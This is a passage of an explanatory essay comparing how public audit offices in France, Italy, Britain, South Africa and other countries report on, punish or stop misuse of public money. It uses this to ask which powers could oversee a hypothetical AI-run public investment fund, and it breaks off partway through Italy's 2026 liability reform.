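# Courts of accounts that can sanction and audit offices that can only report: which could check an AI fund manager

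## Public audit offices and their three powers: to report, to punish and to stop

A supreme audit institution is a country's highest auditor of public money. It is independent of the government and examines the accounts and spending of ministries, agencies and other public bodies. Nearly every state has one. France has a Cour des comptes (court of accounts), Italy a Corte dei conti, and Brazil a Tribunal de Contas da União. The United Kingdom has a National Audit Office, headed by the Comptroller and Auditor General.

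Public audit bodies differ widely in their powers. The French, Italian and Brazilian courts of accounts can impose legal consequences on an official who mishandles public money. The British audit office can publish a critical report, but Parliament and the government decide how to respond.

Lawyers and auditors have long compared these arrangements with human officials in mind. The comparison changes if a government hands a public investment fund to an AI system that chooses and makes the investments itself. A fine works because somebody fears paying it, and an order to halt a payment works because the payment can wait. Neither condition may hold when software does the buying. Whether each of the auditor's powers would still work depends on what it acts on, which the usual labels for audit institutions obscure.

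### What public auditors examine

Public audit comes in financial, compliance and performance varieties.

In a financial audit, the auditor checks whether the accounts give a fair picture of the money that came in and went out. For example, the Comptroller and Auditor General certifies in HM Treasury's *Consolidated Fund Annual Report and Account 2025-26* (2026) that the accounts of the Consolidated Fund, the British central government's current account, properly present its receipts and payments for the year to 31 March 2026.

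A compliance audit tests spending against the rules. The same British certificate also includes an opinion on "regularity", which covers whether the money went to the purposes Parliament intended and whether the transactions conformed to the legal authorities that govern them. This opinion has to be separate because a ministry can keep accurate accounts of unlawful spending.

A performance audit assesses value for money, such as whether a hospital-building programme could have delivered the same number of beds for less. In Britain the *National Audit Act 1983* (1983) empowers the Comptroller and Auditor General to examine the "economy, efficiency and effectiveness" with which a public body has used its resources. Under the next subsection, this power does not extend to questioning the merits of the body's policy objectives. That limit would matter a good deal for an investment fund. If a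 legislature tells a fund to accept large swings in value in return for growth, a British-style auditor can examine how well the fund carried out the instruction, but not whether the instruction was wise.

An audit finding of any of these kinds carries no penalty by itself. *Principles of jurisdictional activities of SAIs* (2019) separates auditing, which creates no personal liability for the people under audit, from judging, which does. The International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), the world association of these bodies, published the standard.

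### The judicial, Westminster and board models

Supreme audit institutions are usually classified by model. Miller's *Overview of the different models of SAIs* describes three and gives most of its space to the judicial model, which is used by the French Cour des comptes, where he is a senior auditor.

Under the judicial or Napoleonic model, the institution both audits and gives judgments. The Cour des comptes dates from 1807. Miller recounts how Cambacérès, one of Napoleon's chief legal advisers, recommended the design to him, arguing that rendering an account is much like a trial, with the person who owes the account on one side and the person who receives it on the other. The court at first dealt with public accountants, the officials who collected revenue and paid bills and had to justify every entry. It has since focused more on the managers who decide what to spend. The model spread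 around the Mediterranean, into the Middle East, and to French- and Portuguese-speaking countries and many Spanish-speaking ones.

The *Exchequer and Audit Departments Act, 1866* (Irish Statute Book) gave the Westminster, or parliamentary, model its modern British form. An independent office audits the government for the legislature, and a committee of legislators, often called the Public Accounts Committee, then takes up the findings. Miller places Britain, the countries that inherited British institutions, the United States and the Scandinavian countries in this group.

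The board model comes from Germany and spread to Central and Eastern Europe. A college of members decides together, as a bench of judges would, but it cannot issue judgments. OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026), a joint study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and INTOSAI's development arm, treats the board model as derived from the other two.

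Courts of accounts are a minority of public audit offices. According to INTOSAI Journal's *Supreme Audit Institutions with Jurisdictional Powers* (2024), about a quarter of INTOSAI's members give judgments. That fits Miller's figure of some fifty countries, since INTOSAI has just under 200 members. The OECD/IDI study found a similar share in its sample of 95 countries, of which 20 (21%) had the judicial model, 59 the legislative and 16 the board. Miller reports that most courts of accounts issue dozens of rulings, the Italian court several hundred and the Brazilian court several thousand.

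The opening editorial in the same issue of the journal names Latvia, South Africa and Thailand as countries that have recently equipped their audit institutions to sanction the misuse of public money. This is fair for South Africa but needs qualifying for the other two.

The Dullah Omar Institute's *The Auditor-General's new teeth in action* explains that before 2019, the South African Auditor-General could only report problems and recommend improvements to municipalities, which were largely free to ignore them. Since 1 April 2019, amendments have allowed the Auditor-General to issue binding orders and to make an official who ignores them repay a loss. The first demand for repayment came only in late 2025.

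Latvia's audit office gained the right to order the recovery of losses on 1 August 2019. According to LSM's *State Audit Office acquires the right to recover losses*, the audited body must try to recover the money first, and the officials concerned can appeal to the courts. The results so far are small. State Audit Office of Latvia's *The loss recovery mechanism of the State Audit Office Law is working* (2025) reports 26 proceedings in about six years and roughly 110,000 euros recovered. In eight of the proceedings, the office dropped the whole claim because it found neither malicious intent nor gross negligence, meaning carelessness serious enough to make an official liable without any intent to harm. The journal issue that lists Latvia among the sanctioning countries also carries an article saying that the Latvian office has no right to decide on punishing officials. Both statements can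 be true if "punish" is read strictly, because the office can only order officials to make good a loss.

Thailand's power is older than the editorial suggests. Sabyeroop, in *Duties and Powers of the State Audit Commission of Thailand*, traces it to an act of 1999 and regulations of 2001, which set graded fines of up to twelve months' salary. A 2018 law kept the fines and their ceiling, alongside public reprimands and disciplinary punishment. Sabyeroop, who sits on the commission, explains that Thailand had the French model in mind but gave the power to a board because it could not establish a court quickly enough.

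In Thailand a board can fine officials, in Latvia a collegial audit office can make them repay losses, and in South Africa an auditor-general on the Westminster pattern can do something similar. The model a country follows shows how its audit institution makes decisions and to whom it reports, but is a poor guide to what action it can take against anyone.

### Reporting, punishing and stopping

It is more useful to ask separately about three powers.

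Every supreme audit institution has the power to report, which is the right to examine public bodies and publish the findings. Its effect depends on journalists, ministers, legislators who call officials in for questioning, and managers who want to avoid public criticism.

The power to punish, in the broad sense, is the power to make a named individual bear a legal consequence, such as a fine, an order to repay a loss or a disciplinary penalty. Gettliffe, in *The seven essential benefits from the exercise of SAIs with jurisdictional functions*, distinguishes the remedial aim of such judgments from the dissuasive one. A repayment order starts from the size of the loss and a fine from the seriousness of the fault, so a minor error that causes a large loss may lead to a large repayment order but only a small fine. An audit office can use this power only after the event and only against a person.

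The power to stop applies to an act, and the auditor can use it even if nobody is at fault. It may take the form of prior approval, which an act must receive before it takes legal effect, or a suspension order, which temporarily halts a tender, contract or payment while the auditor decides the case. The auditor can use this power only while the act can still be delayed.

| Country | Report | Punish a person | Stop an act |
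|---|---|---|---|
| France | Yes | Yes, chiefly by fines | No |
| Italy | Yes | Yes, chiefly by orders to repay losses | Yes, by prior approval of certain government acts |
| Brazil | Yes | Yes, by fines and orders to repay losses | Yes, by suspension orders, for example against a tender |
| United Kingdom | Yes | No | At one point only: the release of money from the Consolidated Fund, which requires Parliament's authority |
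| South Africa | Yes | Yes, on conditions: repayment by an official who has ignored a binding order to recover a loss | No express power to suspend a tender, contract or payment |

Britain has an entry in the last column because the head of the National Audit Office, the Comptroller and Auditor General, has a role in releasing public money as well as publishing reports. For sums that Parliament has authorised, the Treasury sends a requisition to the Comptroller and Auditor General, who grants it a credit on the government's account at the Bank of England. Departments can't receive the money until this credit is granted. The current provision, *Payment out of Consolidated Fund*, states that the Comptroller and Auditor General "shall" grant the credit, so the auditor can check only whether a payment is legal and can't hold back one that Parliament has authorised but that the auditor thinks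 foolish.

It is nonetheless a real check, and it has existed since the 1866 act, under which the Treasury's payment orders drew on credits that the Comptroller and Auditor General granted. HM Treasury still lists it among its controls against fraudulent or mistaken payments. A section of the National Audit Office "approves regularity of payments in advance" and reconciles the transactions daily. Payments from the Consolidated Fund came to £915.8 billion in 2025-26, some of it transfers within government. But the check applies only to payments out of the central account. Once a department or a fund has its money, the Comptroller and Auditor General cannot block a contract, a grant or a purchase of shares.

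South Africa's Auditor-General can make an official liable for money the state has lost, but only under the conditions set by the *Public Audit Amendment Act, 2018*, in the Government Gazette (2018). The process begins when an audit finds a "material irregularity". This is a breach of law, fraud, theft or breach of fiduciary duty that has caused, or is likely to cause, a significant financial loss, the misuse or loss of an important public resource, or substantial harm to a public body or the general public. If the head of the audited body does not carry out the audit report's recommendations, the Auditor-General must take binding remedial action. If the irregularity also cost the state money and the head ignores the order to recover it, the Auditor-General must issue a certificate of debt for the amount. The head of the body then owes the money, even if someone else caused the loss.

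The Auditor-General of South Africa cannot issue a certificate of debt if the state has lost no money. In that case, the office's *Material Irregularity Regulations* (2019) allow milder measures, such as notifying the legislature or taking legal action.

### What INTOSAI requires of an auditor that judges

Gettliffe argues that having the same institution audit and judge saves time, because a court of accounts can act on its own findings without waiting for a prosecutor or another court. He adds that judges who regularly audit public bodies know where irregularities tend to be. These arguments are reasonable, but he promotes the international activities of the French Cour des comptes, and his article openly advocates the model without giving any figures. The arrangement also has an obvious danger, which is that an institution may judge an official on the same facts it has already criticised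 in an audit report.

Much of INTOSAI's 2019 standard, INTOSAI-P 50, guards against this. Its twelve principles require, among other things, that the law define the duties, offences and sanctions in advance. Miller (2024) writes in *Overview of the INTOSAI-P 50* that an audit institution cannot set itself up as a court or sanction a fault for which the law has not precisely laid down the conditions. The judges also need legal guarantees of their independence, in particular against removal from office.

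The standard's principle on impartiality bars judges from deciding a case they helped to investigate. Its definition of investigators is slightly inconsistent with this rule, because it describes them as "ideally" taking no part in the decision.

The accused official has a right to a public hearing before independent and impartial judges. INTOSAI says this involves prompt and detailed notice of the accusation, enough time to prepare, access to the whole file, a lawyer if the official wants one, and a judgment that gives reasons. The judgment must also be open to review, by appeal or annulment.

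The law must set a period after which an irregularity can no longer be prosecuted, because evidence goes missing and officials should not live under threat into their retirement. Once proceedings begin, they must also finish within a reasonable time. The remaining principles cover access to information, enforcement, double punishment, quality control and the publication of judgments.

These requirements are enforceable mainly through national law, since INTOSAI only encourages its members to apply them in whatever way suits their own legal systems. But it warns that a lack of independence, impartiality or a fair hearing can void a judgment. An auditor who only reports faces no comparable risk, because a badly run audit may embarrass the office but leaves no judgment for a higher court to strike down.

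The standard also allows such an auditor to judge accountable persons, meaning individuals whom the law makes answerable before a court of accounts. INTOSAI's list includes managers of public funds, public accountants, elected officials where the law allows it, and anyone who interferes in public management without legal authority. These people pay "from their personal funds". Because the definition covers only individuals, it excludes companies and computer programs, though national laws may reach further.

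### A fund on which to test the powers

Suppose a country has a public investment fund worth 1 trillion euros. The legislature has set its mandate, the written rules on what the fund may buy, how much risk it may take and what it is for. An AI fund manager chooses the investments within that mandate and places 10,000 orders a day, or 2.5 million in a year of 250 trading days. No person approves individual orders. A board of five people, each paid 200,000 euros a year, oversees the fund. A private company supplies the AI model under a contract.

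A loss of 1% would cost this fund 10 billion euros. The five board members together earn 1 million euros a year, so they would need 10,000 years to repay the loss from their salaries. If the country instead had fines on the Thai scale, an auditor could collect at most 1 million euros from the five together for a single offence.

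## How the British audit office works through reports to Parliament

Britain relies on the reports of the National Audit Office rather than trying to recover losses on that scale from the people in charge. The office is small for the job. According to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026), it has about 1,100 staff and a net cost of £110 million a year, while the government spends about £1.1 trillion. In 2025-26 the office certified 413 sets of accounts and published 61 value-for-money reports, its name for performance audits and related studies.

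The main user of these reports is the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which questions officials about their spending. It held 57 hearings with the office's support in 2025-26. The governing party usually has a majority on the committee, as it does in the Commons, but the chair is by convention an opposition MP.

### One report from start to finish

A recent report on National Savings & Investments (NS&I), the state savings bank best known for Premium Bonds, shows the sequence. NS&I borrows from the public on the government's behalf, and its 25 million customers have over £240 billion invested with it. Since 1999 a single contractor, now called Atos, has run most of its operations. In 2020 NS&I began a programme to split that work into several smaller contracts and modernise its computer systems. It planned to finish most of this by March 2024.

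The Comptroller and Auditor General, Gareth Davies, chooses the subjects. His powers include deciding whether and when to carry out an examination, according to the National Audit Office's *The Comptroller and Auditor General powers* (2016). The *National Audit Act 1983* required the holder of the post to consider the committee's proposals but did not require him to adopt them. In this case the warning signs were already public. The committee had criticised the programme's delays in March 2024, and the government's own project reviewers had rated it "red", meaning that success appeared unachievable. The National Audit Office's *National Savings & Investments’ Business Transformation Programme* (2025) gives both as reasons for the study.

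The auditors gathered evidence between May and October 2025. They have a legal right to see documents and ask for explanations, and they used it to read business cases, risk registers, contracts and internal audit reports. They also interviewed NS&I's managers and board members, Treasury officials and the main suppliers.

Before publication, the office sends its draft to the audited body, whose senior official confirms or disputes the facts. This is meant to prevent arguments about figures at the later hearing. At NS&I, however, the figures were uncertain. Its business case of October 2024 put spending over the three years to March 2024 at £200 million. NS&I told the auditors the correct figure was £111 million, because the higher one had mistakenly included costs up to October 2024. The auditors matched the new figure to an extract from NS&I's accounting system but did not audit how NS&I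 had produced the extract, and they warned readers to treat the revised cost estimates with caution.

Davies signed the report on 7 November and the office published it on 14 November 2025. NS&I had spent the £111 million without modernising any live service. The programme's expected end had slipped four years, to March 2028. NS&I now put the total cost to 2030-31, including running costs and the Atos contract, at £3.0 billion, £1.3 billion more than in 2020. The office gave no verdict on value for money, citing the state of the programme.

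The committee held its hearing five weeks later, on 18 December. The Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) lists five witnesses, among them NS&I's chief executive, Dax Harkins, and the Treasury's most senior civil servant, James Bowler. Davies and the director of the study also attended. On 13 January 2026 NS&I wrote to the committee in response to requests members made at the hearing.

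The Public Accounts Committee published its own report, *NS&I's transformation programme* (2026), on 13 February. It concluded that NS&I had "no workable plan, and no idea of eventual cost". The committee told NS&I to stop trying to fit the work in before March 2028, and to send it a realistic plan and a new cost estimate within six months.

The government answers such reports in a formal paper to Parliament. HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2026) covered six committee reports, and the committee's website dates the reply on NS&I to 7 April. Follow-up then continues by letter. NS&I wrote about the programme on 14 July 2026, and the committee published the letter in September. The Treasury also issues regular updates on earlier promises. HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes Progress Report* (2025), published in December, included committee reports from as far back as the 2017-19 parliamentary session.

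A second case moved at a similar pace. The National Audit Office's *Energy efficiency installations under the Energy Company Obligation* (2025) examined a scheme in which energy suppliers pay for home insulation. The responsible department and the energy regulator believed 98% of the homes with external wall insulation had major faults. The later dates come from the Public Accounts Committee's *Faulty energy efficiency installations* (2025).

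| Step | NS&I programme | Home insulation |
|---|---|---|
| Audit office publishes | 14 November 2025 | 14 October 2025 |
| Committee hearing | 18 December 2025 | 13 November 2025 |
| Committee report | 13 February 2026 | 23 January 2026 |
| Government reply | 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 |
| Follow-up letter | 14 July 2026, from NS&I | 21 May 2026, from the committee |

The government replied 144 days after publication in one case and 175 days after in the other. In 144 days, about 100 of them trading days, the AI fund manager in the example would place roughly a million orders.

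### Where the pressure comes from

Much of this falls on the accounting officer, the senior official in each department or agency who answers personally to Parliament for its spending. At NS&I this is the chief executive, whom the board only advises. Harkins therefore had to defend the programme in public, with the auditor in the room. NS&I's witnesses could not tell the committee how much they had spent to date. When members asked how NS&I could be confident of its timetable without an agreed plan, the reply was that this was a "good question". The committee included both exchanges in its report.

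Harkins left in March 2026. Dunton (2026), in *NS&I offers up to £220k for next chief executive*, attributes his departure to the failing programme and a second scandal, in which NS&I had failed to pay about £476 million to the relatives of customers who had died. The audit office deserves at most part of the credit for his departure, because it had left NS&I's management of customers' savings out of its study. Investment International's *NSI boss replaced over missing savings scandal* reports that a newspaper, The Telegraph, revealed the missing money.

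If an accounting officer considers a minister's spending proposal irregular, improper, unworkable or poor value, the officer asks for a written ministerial direction. Once the minister gives it, the officer carries it out and the minister, rather than the officer, is responsible for the decision. The officer sends the papers to the Comptroller and Auditor General, and the government normally publishes them.

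In April 2022, for example, the Home Office's most senior official, Matthew Rycroft, asked for a ministerial direction on the plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda. He could not judge the plan value for money because he saw too little evidence that it would deter others from coming. The home secretary, Priti Patel, gave the direction and the government went ahead. The procedure makes a minister answerable for a doubtful decision but does not stop the spending.

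Press coverage spreads the criticism beyond Parliament. Computer Weekly took the headline *NS&I’s digital overhaul £1.3bn over budget* from the audit report, and Scottish Financial News took *NS&I transformation labelled ‘full-spectrum disaster’ as costs hit £3bn* from the committee. The audit office treats publicity as part of its work. In 2025-26 it counted 7,034 mentions or appearances in broadcast outlets, regional media and podcasts; its target was 8,000.

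The audit office can also put pressure on public bodies through their annual accounts. When the Comptroller and Auditor General cannot confirm that a body's accounts are fair, or that its spending followed Parliament's wishes, he qualifies his opinion, certifying the accounts with a stated exception. He issued 23 qualified opinions in 2025-26. The Environment Agency got rid of its qualification on the 2024-25 accounts after overhauling how it valued assets such as flood defences. But successive auditors have qualified the accounts of the Department for Work and Pensions and its predecessors every year since 1988-89 because of fraud and error in benefits, and the department has continued to pay those benefits. In May 2026 the committee asked the Treasury to give more help to departments with qualified accounts and to report on the results in a year, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote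 (2026).

All of this depends on the auditor getting the facts right. According to the National Audit Office's *Transparency Report 2025-26* (2026), outside reviewers examined 20 of the office's value-for-money reports and found that 19 met the required standards. Internal reviewers passed 10 of 12.

### What the office may not do

The National Audit Office has no power to punish and little power to stop spending. The *National Audit Act 1983* also bars it from questioning the merits of policy objectives, a limit the office defends as vital to its independence because it keeps the auditor out of politics. The office can still severely criticise how a department pursued its aim. Its 2001 report on the Treasury's gold sales examined how the Treasury sold the gold but not whether it should have sold any.

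The National Audit Office also has limited reach over private companies. In the insulation case, two private bodies, TrustMark and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, had central roles in checking quality. The office does not audit either, so it relied on their cooperation and on information that the department and regulator held. It did not inspect any homes itself. A government that buys its AI fund manager from a private supplier would need to settle the auditor's access in the contract or in law.

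### Recommendations and savings

The National Audit Office made 1,716 recommendations in its value-for-money and related work between April 2019 and March 2025. By its latest count, the government had accepted 1,655 of them at least in part (96%), had implemented 1,178 (69%) and was still working on another 401. A year earlier, the shares accepted and implemented were 93% and 60%.

The second figure is more useful because implementing a recommendation takes work, while a department loses little by accepting one, particularly when partial acceptance counts. But counting recommendations gives a small change in guidance the same weight as the rescue of a billion-pound programme.

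The office also puts a value on its work, which it calls financial impact. For 2025 it claimed £2.6 billion, or about £24 for every pound the office cost. That ratio had more than halved in a year, from £53 in 2024, according to the National Audit Office's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024-25* (2025).

To enter the total, a benefit must have a causal link to the office's work and must already have occurred. The audited body has to confirm that the data and calculations are reasonable. The office then claims a share according to its influence:

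- 100% if the body would not otherwise have acted
- 50% if the office encouraged a body that may already have intended to act
- 25% if it only added momentum to work already under way

If a department saved £40 million through a reform that it was already carrying out, for example, the office could claim £10 million.

Only part of the total is savings, because the office also counts benefits to the public, even if the state gives up income. For example, it claimed £15 million for the abolition of an application fee for child maintenance. Of the 19 items worth more than £5 million, 17 were recurring, so the office can claim for the same reform over several years.

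Some of the claims depend on estimates of what might otherwise have happened. The office valued its influence on the government's energy bill support at £443 million by estimating the fraud and error that would have occurred at rates like those of the earlier COVID-19 schemes. The department estimated fraud and error at 0.7% in the energy schemes, compared with 4.6% in the pandemic grants for businesses, but the office concedes that a precise like-for-like comparison is impossible.

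The Treasury disputed two other items, both cuts to tax reliefs, arguing that these were policy changes Parliament had made by law. They came to about £635 million, or a quarter of the total. The office replied that the changes resulted partly from its work. Without these two items, the return would fall to about £18 for every pound, still above the office's target of £15. An outside accounting firm, Crowe, reviewed the claims and found them reasonable under the office's method. But because a panel of the office's own senior staff decides how much credit to take, the total is best read as a careful estimate by an interested party.

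### When English auditors could make councillors pay

English auditors once had a much harsher power, called surcharge, though only over local government. If a council lost money through wilful misconduct, its auditor could certify the loss, and the people responsible then owed the council that amount.

The most famous case, known as "homes for votes", arose at Westminster City Council in London. In the late 1980s its Conservative leader, Dame Shirley Porter, and her deputy, David Weeks, promoted the sale of council homes in marginal wards. They thought buyers were more likely than council tenants to vote Conservative.

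John Magill, an accountant whom the Audit Commission had appointed as the council's auditor, made his allegations public in 1994. He eventually found that the two politicians had caused a loss of about £31 million, according to *Wilful Misconduct* (2002), a legal commentary on the case. Their liability was joint and several, so the council could pursue either for the whole sum.

They went to court, and the Divisional Court upheld Magill's decision. The Court of Appeal reversed it on 30 April 1999, clearing both of wilful misconduct. In the House of Lords' *Magill v Porter* (2001), Lord Bingham described the question as whether the auditor should have certified any sum and, if so, how much. On 13 December 2001 the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for the auditor. By then the sum was £26.5 million, according to The Independent's *Porter is ordered to repay £26.5m in votes scandal*.

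The final ruling came seven years after Magill's allegations, and Porter did not settle until 2004. She agreed to pay £12.3 million, less than half of what the court had ordered even before interest was added. Porter was an heiress to the Tesco supermarket fortune, and few councillors could have paid a tenth of the settlement.

Parliament had abolished surcharge by then, in the Local Government Act 2000, after the Committee on Standards in Public Life, an official advisory body, recommended doing so in 1997. The Act gave auditors the milder power to issue advisory notices instead. Critics had objected that ministers and civil servants faced nothing comparable. They also complained that a single auditor investigated the case, decided who was guilty and set the amount, a mixture of roles that INTOSAI's standard now warns against. Porter and Weeks raised this second complaint too. The Law Lords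 rejected it because the accused could have a court rehear the whole case, but that safeguard is also partly why the proceedings took so long.

### Can a government ignore the reports?

A government with a loyal majority in the Commons can accept a critical report, promise to do better and carry on as before. NS&I provides some evidence that this happens. In 2023 the audit office recommended that NS&I draw up a plan for the skills it needed, and in February 2026 the Public Accounts Committee was still asking to see its strategy. The Treasury approved NS&I's business cases in 2020 and 2023 subject to conditions, but the committee found "no consequences for not delivering".

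The committee's report was scathing, even though two of the five MPs at the December hearing belonged to the governing Labour Party. Before it came out, the Treasury appointed David Goldstone, an experienced overseer of public spending, in December 2025 to advise on the programme, and told the committee that it had asked him to take up the issues in the audit report. So ministers seldom ignore these reports outright, but they can take years to act on them, and no one can force them to act sooner.

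Defenders of the British model reply that officials are more open with an auditor who cannot punish them. This is plausible. NS&I told the auditors about the error in its own business case, and Treasury officials admitted that they could have acted sooner to strengthen NS&I's board. Officials who expected to be held personally liable for £111 million would probably have consulted lawyers first. But the auditors had a legal right to the documents anyway, so these admissions do not prove that officials were open because they faced no penalties.

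Some evidence points the other way. Airforce Technology reported that the Ministry of Defence did not brief the audit office about a leak of Afghans' personal data until a court order keeping the matter secret had been lifted. The ministry had a reason for silence unrelated to fines. A proper test would compare what similar officials disclose to auditors who can punish them and to auditors who cannot, and a few British cases are not enough to make that comparison.

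Until recently, NS&I did not produce financial reports that separated the programme's spending from its other spending, so its managers had no reliable figure to disclose. This was probably a bigger obstacle to disclosure than fear of punishment.

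## Personal liability: fines in France, repayment of losses in Italy

The British auditors could not make anyone at NS&I repay any of the £111 million. In France or Italy, an official in that position might have been brought before a court of accounts and made to pay personally, chiefly through a fine in France and through an order to repay part of the loss in Italy. Since January 2026, that part has been small for large losses.

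### How French accountants used to pay for missing money

For most of its history, France placed the heaviest liability on its public accountants, who have to check the paperwork before they pay a bill. If cash went missing or an accountant paid a bill without the required documents, the accountant personally owed the state that sum. The Cour des comptes judged the accounts, not the accountant's conduct, so an accountant could be liable without having been careless.

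In practice the rule was less strict than it looked. Accountants took out insurance, and when the court ordered one to repay a large sum, the budget minister, who could waive most of the debt, would cancel much of it.

Managers usually had more influence over how well the state spent its money. A separate body, the Cour de discipline budgétaire et financière (court of budgetary and financial discipline), could fine them, but it issued only a handful of judgments a year.

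An ordinance of 23 March 2022 replaced both arrangements with a single system of fines, which took effect on 1 January 2023. Accountants and managers now answer to the Cour des comptes under the same rules. An accountant who pays a bill wrongly may be fined but no longer has to refund the bill. The change therefore ended a form of compensation that the ministerial waivers had already weakened.

### What the French court can fine

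The Parquet général près la Cour des comptes (2023), the court's prosecution service, explains the new system in *Le régime de responsabilité financière des gestionnaires publics (RFGP)*. The system applies to every natural person who helps to manage a body that the Cour des comptes or its regional counterparts audit, with or without the legal authority to do so. These bodies include ministries, public agencies, state-owned companies and charities that ask the public for donations.

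There are ten offences. Four concern formal rules:

- committing money without following the budget controls
- committing money without the authority to do so
- failing to produce accounts
- de facto management, which means handling public money without a legal right to it

For these four, prosecutors need not show that the state lost anything. Three more offences cover officials who fail to carry out court judgments or obstruct a compulsory payment. Another covers officials who, out of personal interest, break their duties in order to give themselves or someone else an unjustified advantage.

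The remaining two offences require a significant financial loss. For the main one, prosecutors must prove that the official broke a rule on public revenue, spending or property, that the breach was a serious fault, and that it caused the loss. They do not have to prove intent. To decide whether a loss is significant, the court compares it with the budget of the body or department for which the official was responsible. A prosecutor would therefore struggle to show that a loss of 1 million euros was significant in a fund worth 1 trillion euros.

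The other offence applies to people who run state-owned companies or local public bodies. They can be liable for a significant loss if they acted plainly against the organisation's interests, failed seriously in the checks required of them, or repeatedly neglected their management duties. For an investment fund set up as a state-owned company, this may well be the more important offence, because it covers poor supervision as well as bad decisions.

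The maximum fine in France is six months' pay, or one month's pay for the three formal offences other than de facto management. An official who earns 70,000 euros a year therefore risks at most 35,000 euros, or about 5,800 euros for one of those three. These ceilings are lower than those that applied to managers before the reform took effect in 2023. Because the courts treat the fines as punishment, an official whose misconduct predates the reform also benefits from the lower ceiling.

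Ministers are exempt, and local elected officials generally are too, but both can still be liable for de facto management. Local elected officials can also be liable in some other cases, such as when their authority fails to carry out a court judgment. The exemption of ministers matters for a public investment fund because a minister may well have proposed its mandate or appointed its board. If a minister chose a reckless policy for the fund, a French court could fine the managers who carried it out but not the minister.

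### A French case from audit to appeal

Most cases begin with an ordinary audit, though certain outside authorities can also refer cases to the chief prosecutor. The auditors record an irregularity in their report, the prosecutors give an opinion on it, and a panel of magistrates refers it to the chief prosecutor if it matches one of the ten offences and is serious enough. To judge how serious a case is, magistrates look at the sums involved, the harm, whether there were several irregularities, and whether anyone profited. Lesser irregularities usually end up in the published audit report or in a letter from the prosecutor.

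The chief prosecutor then decides whether to prosecute. The deadline is five years after the conduct for nearly all the offences, and ten years for de facto management. If the prosecutor goes ahead, a magistrate investigates and hears the accused. A trial chamber of the Cour des comptes holds a public hearing and gives judgment. Either side can appeal to the Cour d'appel financière (financial court of appeal), and after that to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, on points of law.

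A judgment of 8 January 2025 shows the kind of conduct that leads to a fine. The case is the first in the Cour des comptes' *Arrêts, avis et communications des juridictions financières 2025* (2026), the official collection of that year's notable rulings. The chair and the director of Assistance aux animaux, an animal-welfare foundation, bought property and signed a contract for lobbying and strategic advice without first asking the board. The foundation's statutes let the chair handle day-to-day management alone.

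The court ruled that renovating buildings the foundation already owned was day-to-day management, because the work only maintained or improved existing property. Buying new buildings was not, because the purchases committed the foundation to long-term choices about its income and its network of shelters. In April 2024 the board declared that it had known about the operations and supported the chair, but the court ruled that later approval could not undo the offence.

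The director had bought the property on the chair's instructions, so the court held the chair responsible for the purchases instead of the director. It also considered that the board had seen the spending in the annual accounts and had never raised concerns. The court imposed fines of 1,500 euros.

Another judgment, from April 2025, concerned a welfare fund for electricity and gas workers on the island of Réunion. Its chair and treasurer had finalised the accounts at least ten months late for seven years in a row. They blamed the national accounting service, disagreements on their board and the pandemic, among other things. The court accepted that there had been difficulties but did not accept that they explained such long delays. It treated the timing as an aggravating factor because the fund was in financial trouble and most needed reliable accounts. The fines were 2,500 and 4,000 euros.

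Both cases involved offences with the lower, one-month ceiling, so these small sums are weak evidence of what the court would do to a manager whose serious fault had cost the state millions.

The first case under the new system concerned Alpexpo, the company that runs Grenoble's exhibition centre. The Cour des comptes gave judgment on 11 May 2023. The Cour d'appel financière decided the appeal eight months later, on 12 January 2024, in its first ruling. The Westminster surcharge case took far longer.

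The Constitutional Council has since forced one change to the cap on fines. Two leaders of the chamber of agriculture in Loir-et-Cher, on trial for irregular spending, objected to how the cap was set for people who drew no salary. An employee's maximum fine depended on the employee's own pay, while an unpaid chair's depended on the top salary of a senior ministry director, which could be far more than the chair's total income. The trial court found the argument serious in February 2025 and passed it on. The Council struck down the provision on 18 July 2025, and Parliament amended it in the budget law of February 2026. The trial court rejected the leaders' other objections, including the claim that "unjustified advantage" and "financial loss" were too vague to support a punishment.

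### Italian liability for loss to the treasury

In Italy, an official's personal liability depends on the money the state has lost. The Osservatorio sui Conti Pubblici Italiani, a research centre on public finance, defines loss to the treasury as financial damage that an official causes to the public administration on purpose or through gross negligence. A prosecutor at the Corte dei conti brings the claim, and the court decides how much the official must pay.

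In Italy, the prosecutor must prove that the person worked for the administration or provided a service to it, and that they broke the rules of the job, by act or omission, causing a loss to that body or another public body. The prosecutor must also prove intent or gross negligence; ordinary carelessness is not enough. *Scudo erariale e riforma della Corte dei Conti* (imgpress, 2026) recounts that the Constitutional Court accepted this limit in 1998 because fear of liability might otherwise slow or stop public business. From 2020 to the end of 2025, a temporary shield also exempted grossly negligent acts, but not omissions.

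Even before the latest reform, officials did not always have to repay the whole loss. Since 1923 the law has allowed the court to charge an official with "all or part" of it. Judges reduced the sum if, for example, the official was inexperienced, the rules were hard to apply or the office was badly organised. They had wide discretion, but gave smaller reductions for more serious negligence and none if the official had acted intentionally.

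A medical case from Genoa illustrates both the old approach and the new one. In 2014 a hospital patient had a lumbar puncture while taking anticoagulants, a combination that medical guidelines rule out. He lost the use of his legs. The local health authority settled for 1.35 million euros, of which 1.25 million went to the patient and the rest to his lawyers. In December 2016 the authority sent the file to the Corte dei conti's prosecutor.

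The prosecutor pursued three doctors. One closed his case by paying 90,000 euros under a shortened procedure. In November 2024 the regional court ordered the other two to pay 945,000 and 135,000 euros, or 70% and 10% of the settlement. The doctor who owed the larger sum appealed, arguing that the puncture had not caused the injury and that, even if it had, the case was too complicated for his mistake to count as gross negligence.

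Parliament changed the law while the appeal was pending. According to the Corte dei conti's *Ordinanza 9/2026* (2026), the doctor then argued that the new limit applied to him, so he could owe no more than twice his gross pay for 2014, which came to 170,000 euros. That would cut his bill by more than four-fifths, in a case that had begun twelve years earlier.

### What Italy changed in January 2026

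*Legge 7 gennaio 2026, n. 1* (2026), often called the Foti law after its sponsor, redefines gross negligence, limits what a negligent official can owe, and requires officials who manage public money to carry insurance.

Under the new definition, gross negligence means a manifest breach of the applicable law or a misrepresentation of the facts. It also includes asserting a fact that the case file indisputably rules out, or denying one that the file indisputably proves. To decide whether a breach was manifest, the court considers how clear and precise the rule was and whether the official had any excuse. An official who followed the prevailing case law or the opinion of a competent authority is not grossly negligent.

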